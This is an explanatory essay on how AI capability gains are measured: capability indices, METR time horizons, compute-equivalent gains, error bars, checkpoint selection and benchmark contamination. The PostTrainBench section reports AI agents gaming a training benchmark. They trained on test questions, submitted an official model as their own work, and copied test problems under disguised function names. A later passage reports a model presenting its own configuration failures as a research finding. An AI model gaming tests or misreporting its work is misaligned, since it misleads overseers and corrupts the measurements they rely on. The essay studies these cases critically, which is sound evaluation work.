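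The scores determine only relative positions. Adding 1,000 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets two models' values by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 had a score of 2.7 on the scale Epoch used at first. A model at 150 is not "15% better" than one at 130, because the zero point is arbitrary. But Epoch describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend means faster progress.

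#### The Bayesian revision of November 2026

Until November 2026, Epoch calculated a single best-fitting set of values, with a mild penalty that shrank the slopes. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, replaced this with a method that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and lets analysts compare models directly. The new fit normally produces 4,000 plausible sets of values, each covering all the models and benchmarks. A model's published index is its average ability across these sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. An analyst can estimate the probability that one model is better than another by counting the share of sets in which its ability is higher. This probability can't be worked out from the two models' separate intervals, because errors about a benchmark that both models took affect both of them.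 The two anchor models have no interval, since every other model's uncertainty is relative to them.

The revision also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Suppose a benchmark's scores typically vary by 5 points when the expected score is 50%. Under Epoch's formula, they vary by only 2.2 points when the expected score is 95%. But because the curve is much flatter there, with a slope of 0.1 those 2.2 points correspond to about 4.6 points of ability, while the 5 points at the middle of the curve correspond to only 2. Epoch therefore learns little from a nearly saturated test, and it includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%.

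Epoch records perfect scores as 99.9% because the logistic curve never reaches 100%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% taken alone would place a model 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Recording the same result as 99% would place it 46 points above. A model's other scores reduce this effect but do not necessarily remove it. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) showed that the choice affects ECI scores, especially for the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores.

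The rule about four scores also makes it harder to use the index to measure post-training. A base model may score close to zero on every test of long tasks, while its finished version scores close to the ceiling on the easier tests that the base model can partly do. The tester has to find enough tests of intermediate difficulty to score both versions.

#### One number for many abilities

The index assumes that a single number can describe what a model can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, acknowledges that this is false but adopts the assumption for simplicity. The approximation is still useful because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But it hides differences between types of task, which post-training often produces. For example, according to the publications list on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page, OpenAI's GPT-6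 Astra led the general index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

Those separate figures come from domain-specific versions of the index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how these versions keep the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimate the models' abilities from the tests in one field. A developer whose RL run consisted mostly of programming tasks could correctly report a large gain on the software version and a small one on the general index, and it should report both.

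One could also split ability into several numbers from the start. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* finds four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and an older style of question answering. However, four of its ten fitting runs settled on a second solution, which moved its predicted dates for overtaking humans by a few months to years. There is also little data for fitting even one axis, let alone four. Lewis counts only about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the general index, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

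### The time horizon

METR's time horizon replaces the estimated difficulty of a benchmark with something a tester can measure directly, the time that a task takes a skilled person. If *t* is that time, the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

which is the logistic function again, applied to the difference between the logarithms of *h* and *t*. The quantity *h* is the 50% time horizon, because a task of length *h* gives *p* = 50%. The slope *β* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

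A model with a one-hour horizon and *β* = 1 succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A model with the same horizon but *β* = 0.5 reaches 80% only on tasks shorter than four minutes. Both would appear at the same point on the well-known chart, though most employers would much prefer the first.

The unit is easier to understand than an index point, but also easier to misread. One of the method's main authors stresses in a note published by METR (2026) that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work independently. A model with a two-hour horizon might take ten minutes to complete a task that takes a person two hours. It also can't necessarily do every job that takes a person two hours, since METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and security.

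#### How METR calculates it

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks in some 80 families. The tasks range in length from one second to more than 20 hours. A model usually attempts each task eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. It then finds the *h* and *β* that make the observed results most likely. Tasks in the same family resemble each other, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family of one.

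METR calculates confidence intervals by drawing random samples from its data, first of task families, then of tasks, then of attempts, and recalculating the horizon for each sample. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite.

Time-horizon estimates depend a great deal on the tasks in the suite. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. It also changed 53 tasks, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software, but this had a smaller effect than the task changes. The estimates for the same trained models changed as follows.

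| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Time horizon estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time measured since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one measured since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and that the new suite is better. Still, the roughly 20% drop in the measured doubling time came almost entirely from the choice of tasks. It therefore makes sense to check whether the suite changed before reading an acceleration of that size off a time horizon chart.

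#### Why the intervals widen at the top

To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. It has plenty for a model with a one-hour horizon. But few tasks are long enough to show where a model that passes most eight-hour tasks begins to fail, so the estimate moves when one or two of these long tasks drop out of a sample. Under the old suite, the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. Doubling the number of long tasks lowered this to 2.3 times, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

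Claude Opus 4.6 shows how sensitive the figures become to the choice of tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at just under 12 hours, but the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

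A model's estimated time horizon also depends on the curve fitted to its results. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A version with one slope for all models predicted unseen tasks best, which suggests that METR's data are not sufficient to estimate a separate slope for each.

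The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of single timings fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. Because the times are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the frontier models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. In March it also fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made the curves too shallow and so inflated recent horizons. The fix lowered some of them by up to 20%.

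METR concludes that most of these choices leave the results inside the published intervals, and that the selection of tasks is the largest source of error. So the time horizon is still good evidence that models can do far longer tasks than they could two years ago. But because its interval spans a factor of four, it's poor evidence for the effect of one post-training run unless that effect is very large.

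It's an even weaker guide to the future. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's data and finds that they match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. A reply under the post points out that measurements going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would probably favour steady exponential growth or something slightly faster.

#### The two scales mostly agree

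The ECI and the time horizon show much the same progress, though on a chart the index rises in a nearly straight line and the horizon rises more and more steeply. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the frontier had gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. That implies a doubling every 4.3 months, which matches METR's figure of 131 days. The match is partly luck, because the periods differ and the conversion is rough, but it also fits the mathematics, since a model's ability on METR's scale is the logarithm of its horizon.

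### Compute-equivalent gain

In their 2023 study, Davidson and colleagues avoid test points altogether and express each improvement in training compute. If a model trained with an amount *C* of compute scores 40%, a new technique lifts it to 55%, and the same kind of model would need an amount *C*′ to reach 55% without the technique, then

compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*.

If *C*′ is five times *C*, the technique is worth a fivefold increase in training compute. This expresses gains on a mathematics benchmark and a reading test in the same unit. The unit has a true zero, so ratios make sense, and it is meaningful to the people who pay for training runs.

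Davidson and colleagues use "post-training enhancements" to mean more than further training, and several of the techniques they include leave the model's parameters unchanged. They sort the techniques into five kinds. Tool enhancements teach a model to use software such as a browser or a calculator. Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives, for example by adding solved examples. Scaffolding enhancements organise the model's work, often among several copies of the model. Solution-choice enhancements produce many answers and select one, and data enhancements improve the examples used for fine-tuning.

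By these estimates, most of the techniques improved performance as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times.

| Technique | Gain in equivalent compute | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use several tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
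| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | about 0.31% | 1 |

The one-time cost was typically below 1% of the cost of the original training. The increase in running cost varied far more, from none to a hundredfold or more, and it determines whether a technique is worth using. A company serving millions of users may not want to pay 200 times as much per answer, but someone who needs a single dangerous answer might.

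Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains from other researchers' published results, and usually got only a lower limit. Toolformer, for instance, has 6.7 billion parameters and beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion and took about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain is therefore more than a factor of 20, provided that no other difference between the two models affected the result. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate and more in the overall range.

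The 3,900-fold figure in the InstructGPT row shows the unit's main weakness. More pre-training does very little to make a model follow instructions, so any technique that does gets an enormous figure, even though fine-tuning was hardly equivalent to making GPT-3 that much larger in general. The gain on one benchmark doesn't carry over to others, and a figure for a whole suite again depends on the choice of tests. The gain also depends on the size of the model, because some techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, help large models more than small ones.

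The estimates are also old. They cover additions to models whose developers spent nearly everything on pre-training, and the cost of under 1% no longer applies to post-training at the frontier. The gain has also become harder to calculate, because the calculation requires a series of models of increasing size without the new technique, and developers no longer release large models trained without RL.

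The scores of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's index still allow a rough estimate for reasoning training. If GPT-4.5's ten-point lead over GPT-4o came from ten times as much pre-training compute (a guess, because the published comparison is with GPT-4), then o3's 22-point lead would be equivalent to about 160 times as much. This estimate extends a line drawn through two models to more than twice its length, and part of o3's lead comes from longer reasoning. It therefore supports little beyond the view that RL produced large gains for the compute it used in 2024 and 2025.

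### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Now that RL is itself a large expense, developers want to know what a longer run would add. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve for this purpose in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU hours. It gives the success rate *R* after an amount *C* of RL compute as

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*),

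where *R*₀ is the success rate before the run, *A* is the ceiling that the run approaches, *M* is the compute at which it has achieved half of the possible gain, and *B* is the steepness.

Suppose a run with *B* = 1 starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the halfway point, 40%, after 10,000 GPU hours. A better recipe with the same ceiling might reach halfway after 2,500 hours and would be at 52% after 10,000. The old recipe would need 40,000 hours to reach 52%, so the improvement is equivalent to four times as much RL compute. A developer can measure this compute-equivalent gain without training a new base model.

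Suppose a third recipe has a ceiling of 70% and the old recipe's halfway point of 10,000 hours. After 90,000 hours it reaches 65%. The old recipe can't reach 65% with any amount of compute, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value. Khatri and colleagues found both kinds of improvement. Some choices raised the ceiling, while many details of the training procedure mainly changed how quickly a run approached it. A recipe that looks better in a short trial can therefore turn out worse in a long one.

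With a stable recipe, they predicted the result of a run of 100,000 GPU hours from its earlier stages, which helps a developer decide whether to continue. The curve is less useful to outsiders because it measures success on held-out problems of the kind used in training, not how far the gain extends to other work. The ceiling is also hard to estimate before the run begins to level off, since very different ceilings can fit the early part of an S-shaped curve.

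### The objection about unequal intervals

To claim that AI progress is accelerating, one needs a scale on which every extra point stands for the same amount of improvement, just as every extra degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature; a correct ranking of models is not enough. Lewis argues that no measure of general AI ability provides such a scale. A pupil who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but we wouldn't call the first pupil 50% better.

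The ECI has the same problem, because its intervals come from the logistic function. On that curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as the same improvement as going from 73% to 88%. Lewis grants that a different curve would change little by itself. In the paper behind the index, a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fitted the scores about as well. But he doubts that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the scores still determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

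A hypothetical index stands at 100, 110, 120, 140 and 160 in successive years, so its yearly gain doubles from 10 to 20 points and progress appears to accelerate. If each point above 120 represents only half as much real improvement as a point below, progress was steady throughout. The arbitrary choice of anchors doesn't affect this comparison, because shifting the whole scale or stretching it evenly leaves the ratio of two rates unchanged. The scale can create or hide an acceleration only if a point represents more improvement in some parts of the scale than in others, and the benchmark scores alone can't show whether it does.

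How large a gain in time horizon looks depends on the scale. Lewis gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to minutes, this one update would be a larger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is 1.3 doublings, a good but ordinary step. Much of the argument over whether progress is "steady" or "exponential" is therefore about units. A commenter on Lewis's essay similarly says that linear growth on the index and exponential growth in the time horizon are the same finding expressed in two ways.

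#### The case of 2024

Lewis applies the objection to a well-known result. In April 2026 Denain and Barry at Epoch examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, which they attributed to reasoning models. The ECI and the time horizon both began rising faster in 2024. Lewis suggests that the tests may have produced some or all of this acceleration. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which is the work those models do best. The tests also changed in another way, as benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones.

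METR's suite similarly joins two kinds of task. Its easiest quarter consists of single actions that take seconds, and most of the rest are longer tasks that require many such actions in a row. Small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long task, so steady improvement on single steps would look faster once models moved on to the longer tasks. The trend does steepen at about that point. If this explains the steepening, the two measures share a fault, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

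Of the four measures, only WeirdML showed no acceleration. It is a single benchmark, so a change in the mix of tests could not have affected it. This supports Lewis's argument, though a single benchmark with a shallow slope could also fail to show a real change. Lewis calls his case far from conclusive, because real acceleration, measured correctly, would produce the same pattern.

#### What the objection leaves standing

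The best reply comes from comparing companies. If a bend in the scale caused the apparent acceleration, every company's trend should steepen at the same index level, regardless of when the company reached it. As nostalgebraist observed, OpenAI's trend steepened in 2024 and Anthropic's steepened in late 2025, at a much higher index level, so one bend can't explain both.

The index may still give reasoning too much weight, as Lewis also suspects. If it does, each company's scores would get an extra boost when it adopted RL, and the trends would steepen at different levels, as they did. Epoch could test this by scoring each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release. If the acceleration remained, the new benchmarks could not have caused it.

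Some comparisons don't require a scale with equal intervals. Suppose that one company reaches 140, 150 and 160 on the index, and a rival reaches the same levels 12, nine and six months later. The rival is catching up, whatever a point is worth, because both companies covered the same stretches of the scale. Epoch used this kind of measure in October 2026, when it put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. A gap in months also makes sense to people who have never heard of the index. But each company passes a given level only once, so to say that its progress is now twice as fast as two years ago, one has to compare two different stretches of the scale and assume that a point is worth the same on both.

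## Checking that a measured gain is real

Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 50% to 55% after a training run, and the tester used the same scaffold, prompts and amount of computing both times. The gain may still come from luck, from choosing the best of several versions of the model, or from test questions in the training data. Even a real gain may be limited to work that closely resembles the test. Checking for luck takes the least effort because it is mostly arithmetic, while checking whether the gain extends to other work takes the most because it requires skilled people's time.

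### Random error

A test is a sample of the questions its makers could have written, and a different sample would have given a different score. If a model can answer a share *p* of all such questions, its score on *n* of them has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The standard error of a 50% score is 2.2 percentage points on 500 questions and 9.1 points on 30. A score falls within two standard errors of the true figure about 95% of the time, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 46% to 54% on 500 questions, and from about 32% to 68% on 30.

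If the tester treats two models' scores as unrelated, the difference between them has a larger standard error than either score. When each score has a standard error of 2.2 points, the difference has a standard error of 3.2, so a five-point gain is only 1.6 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in nine.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to do better by comparing the models question by question. Both took the same test, so an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and much of that shared luck cancels in the difference. If training gains *g* questions and loses *l*, the standard error of the gain is

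√(*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²/*n*) / *n*.

Suppose the old model got 250 of 500 questions right and the new one got 275. If the new model gained 40 questions the old one had missed and lost 15 the old one had got right, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, and the improvement is unlikely to be luck. If it gained 140 and lost 115, the standard error is 3.2 points, and the improvement could easily be luck. Both cases have the same totals, so a reader who sees only 50% and 55% can't tell which one applies. A developer can fix this by publishing the results for each question, or at least the standard error of the difference.

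These formulas assume that the questions are independent. If the 500 questions come in groups of ten, each about one document, a model that misreads the document may get the whole group wrong. If question scores within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of a single overall score rises from 2.2 points to 4.3.

A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. On a test of 30 problems, where the model solves half of them 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, a single run has a standard error of 9.1 points. Averaging 16 runs lowers it to 5.8, but more runs cannot bring it below 5.5, because the remaining error comes from which 30 problems are on the test.

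In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published reasoning models under the same settings with repeated runs. They found that the gains from RL were modest and far below the original claims, while gains from fine-tuning on worked examples held up better. Scores changed with the random seed, the prompt format and even the hardware, and were especially unreliable on small tests such as AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. These findings are a good reason to distrust a claimed gain of three or five points on AIME. They give little reason to doubt a rise like o1's, from 33% to 66%, which would be 2.7 standard errors even on a single run of 30 problems.

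Repeating the test doesn't measure the random variation that comes from training. Two training runs with the same recipe and different random seeds produce different models, and a second run is needed to measure how much they differ. A university group can repeat a run on a small model, but few developers would pay for a second frontier run to get an error bar.

### Picking the best of many versions

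During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and they often release the one with the best test scores. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. That is about 3.4 points on the 500-question test and 14 points on a 30-question test. With 100 checkpoints, the inflation on the 500-question test rises to 5.6 points.

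Reporting the best of ten checkpoints inflates the score, but usually by less than if their errors were independent, because checkpoints from one run mostly get the same questions right. If half of the error variance is common to all ten, the inflation falls from 3.4 points to 2.4. The ordinary error bar doesn't include this inflation, because each checkpoint's score is unbiased by itself and the bias comes only from reporting the highest.

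A drop in score when someone tests the released model on new questions suggests that picking the best checkpoint inflated the original score. A developer can prevent this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its score on another, since luck on the first set doesn't carry over. This makes the reported score less precise. Splitting 500 questions in half, for example, raises its standard error from 2.2 points to 3.2. The baseline also needs the same treatment as the new model, because comparing one run of the old model with the best of ten new checkpoints adds the whole inflation to the measured gain.

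Selecting among benchmarks has the same effect as selecting among checkpoints. If a training run changes nothing and the company tests the resulting model on 40 unrelated benchmarks, about one will show a statistically significant improvement by chance. An announcement that shows only the improved benchmarks is hard to interpret unless it also includes the number the company ran.

The best-known dispute over selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website that shows users two answers from anonymous models and asks which is better. It converts the votes into ratings, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that the site let a small group of companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied.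 In the researchers' simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. They also entered several versions on the real site and found that this could raise a provider's ranking even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

The site's operators rejected the simulation, arguing that the best of several versions may lead because it really is better. Arithmetic supports part of this reply. After 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of roughly six points, so the best of ten identical models would gain only about ten points by luck. Luck would add 100 points only if each version had about 30 votes. After 3,000 votes, then, most of a 100-point gain must come from real differences in how much voters like the versions. Fresh votes after release remove the luck from the winner's score, but a company that can try ten versions on the site's voters and keep their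 favorite still has an advantage over a rival that can try only one.

### Contamination and cheating

Contamination usually shows up as a much higher score on a test's published questions than on new questions of the same difficulty. Testers can write new questions, keep some private, or search the training data for copies, but a search for exact copies misses reworded questions.

AI agents now do some of the training, which adds a second risk. An agent told to raise a score may look for the test answers. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured both how well agents can post-train a model and how often they cheat. Each agent received a small base model, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 processor. It could choose any data and training method, but it could not train on the test questions, alter the scoring software or submit a different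 model. Four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 such jobs, and the researchers ran the leading agents three times on each.

A language model then audited the agent's code and data. If it found cheating, the run received the untrained base model's score. In one extended round, the audit flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 included all 448 questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, in its training data, repeated ten times. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts at training, submitted the official finished model as its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of all the agents and also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. In one flagged run, it copied test problems and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to notice.

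Other cases are less clear. The function-calling benchmark BFCL has a public file labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it, apparently without recognising what it was. Opus 4.6 also looked up which BFCL questions the model it was training had failed, and generated new training examples aimed at those failures. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination. A human team does something similar when it studies its model's mistakes and collects more data of that kind. The main difference is whether the mistakes come from the final test or from a separate practice set.

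Resetting a flagged run to the base score removes the reward for cheating that the auditor catches, but it also makes the average harder to interpret, because an agent with a low average may be bad at training models or may have cheated often. The auditor can also miss cheating or flag honest runs, as Rank and colleagues acknowledge.

#### How much of the gain was training

The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the original developers' post-trained versions. Agents had improved quickly, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months before the paper, scored 9.9%. However, the base models scored 18.1% without further training when the researchers put solved examples in the prompt and dropped the chat formatting. Better prompting alone could therefore produce about two thirds of the best agent's gain. The results for each benchmark, in percent,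 show where the rest came from.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model, better prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
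| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |

Opus 4.6 clearly beat the better prompt only on function calling, where the model has to produce a command in an exact format. Under the benchmark's weights, that test contributes 5.5 points to the average, more than the agent's entire 5.1-point lead over the better prompt. On the other six tests together, training did slightly worse than prompting. Rank and colleagues expected something like this, writing that agents can get from 7.5% to around 30% mostly by teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers, and that going much further probably takes distillation or RL. Nearly all the agents used only fine-tuning on examples.

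The experiment also shows that the result of a single run can depend heavily on luck. Opus 4.6's average on function calling had a standard deviation of 17.8 points across three runs. Its overall lead of 1.6 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro is about 1.3 standard errors, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

In a few cases, an agent's version of a model beat the official one. On GPQA, an agent's Gemma-3-4B scored 33% against the official version's 31%, which Rank and colleagues call a substantial gain. With 448 questions, two points is less than one standard error, and this was the best result among many attempts by many agents, so luck and selection could explain it. The lead on function calling with the same base model, 89% against 67%, is far too large to explain that way. But it came from GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent that had repeatedly trained on the BFCL test questions, so we can trust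 it only if the auditor was right to clear that run.

Newer agents have passed the range that Rank and colleagues thought easy to reach. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for three of the four base models. On one of them, Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average from 4.5% to 36.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 30.8%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. On function calling, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5% and the official version 84%. Kimi K3 scored zero there, the same as the base model, and the score alone doesn't show whether its training failed or the auditor reset it.

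Epoch AI, which republishes the leaderboard, describes the average as a measure of broad skill at post-training, which is a reasonable description of the agent. But the models the agent produces are specialists, because each has to do well on only one benchmark. The official versions also have to hold conversations, write programs, refuse dangerous requests and work in many languages. An agent can therefore beat Google's engineers at function calling without making a model that anyone would prefer to use over the official version.

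### Transfer to other work

A gain can pass all the earlier checks and still be of little use outside the test. To find out whether it is useful there, testers need tasks unlike those in training, preferably including some that only people can grade.

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite. On the combined tasks, the time horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, close to the roughly four months on the earlier chart. Because the tasks changed, the small difference is not good evidence of acceleration.

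Independent analyses of METR's data suggest that the growth rate of models' time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged. Equal growth in the horizon doesn't always reflect equal improvement, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for models. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much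 easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The results were weaker on work that required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models from a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

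METR makes the same distinction when it tests a single model. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", largely because it did well at speeding up the training of a small language model. METR thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

#### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

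Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean the models are two thirds of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements first. Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, even though it had many examples to follow. The models did better at programming and data analysis. Epoch had already removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try.

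*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in the November round, including the two that top Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the index. A company choosing between them by the index alone would have missed this large difference in how well they do Epoch's work. The result may not hold elsewhere. Epoch's October average covered only five kinds of work, so a 25-point change on one of them moves such an average by five points. The graders are also a small group with a house style.

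### Why checkable work might improve faster

We would expect RL to produce much of this pattern, because every attempt has to be graded and a training run makes an enormous number of attempts. A program can run a test suite in seconds, but it may take six months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. In that time, a model could make about 2,800 consecutive attempts at software tasks of the 93-minute length that Microsoft AI reported, and RL makes many attempts in parallel.

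Unreliable grading also slows learning. Suppose half of a model's attempts are good, and a grader judges each correctly only 70% of the time. The average reward gap between good and bad attempts shrinks from 1 to 0.4, so the developer needs about six times as many attempts to get an equally clear signal. If the grader also has a consistent bias, such as scoring long answers too highly, training on more attempts makes the problem worse because the model learns the bias.

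The evidence on acceleration loosely fits this explanation. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Denain and Barry note that the three measures on which they found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to check automatically. They caution that progress in other areas may not have sped up. WeirdML, the one measure without acceleration, gives models no external tools, and recent RL has not focused on that setup. But a program can score WeirdML too. If its trend stayed steady for lack of RL, then acceleration depends on what developers choose to train for, and ease of checking matters mainly because it guides that choice.

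Other causes could produce a similar gap. An Epoch employee knows things about the organisation that no prompt includes, and a new human contractor might fail some of the same tasks. Open-ended jobs are often longer, so errors have more time to accumulate. Developers also put more effort into scaffolds for programming than for graphic design. A comparison of levels can also depend on the pass mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that horizons extrapolated from public benchmarks, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own internal work. The two figures come from different tasks with different standards of success, so their ratio can't measure poor transfer alone.

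Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, objects that people assume models are improving slowly at a task because they are worse at it. He points to LMCA, a benchmark by the nonprofit Redwood Research in which models and experts score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Models still do worse than the experts, but if the trend since 2023 continues, they would match them in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd argues that checkability is a matter of degree, that the usual training methods still work on less checkable tasks but take longer, and that skills carry over from one kind of task to the other.

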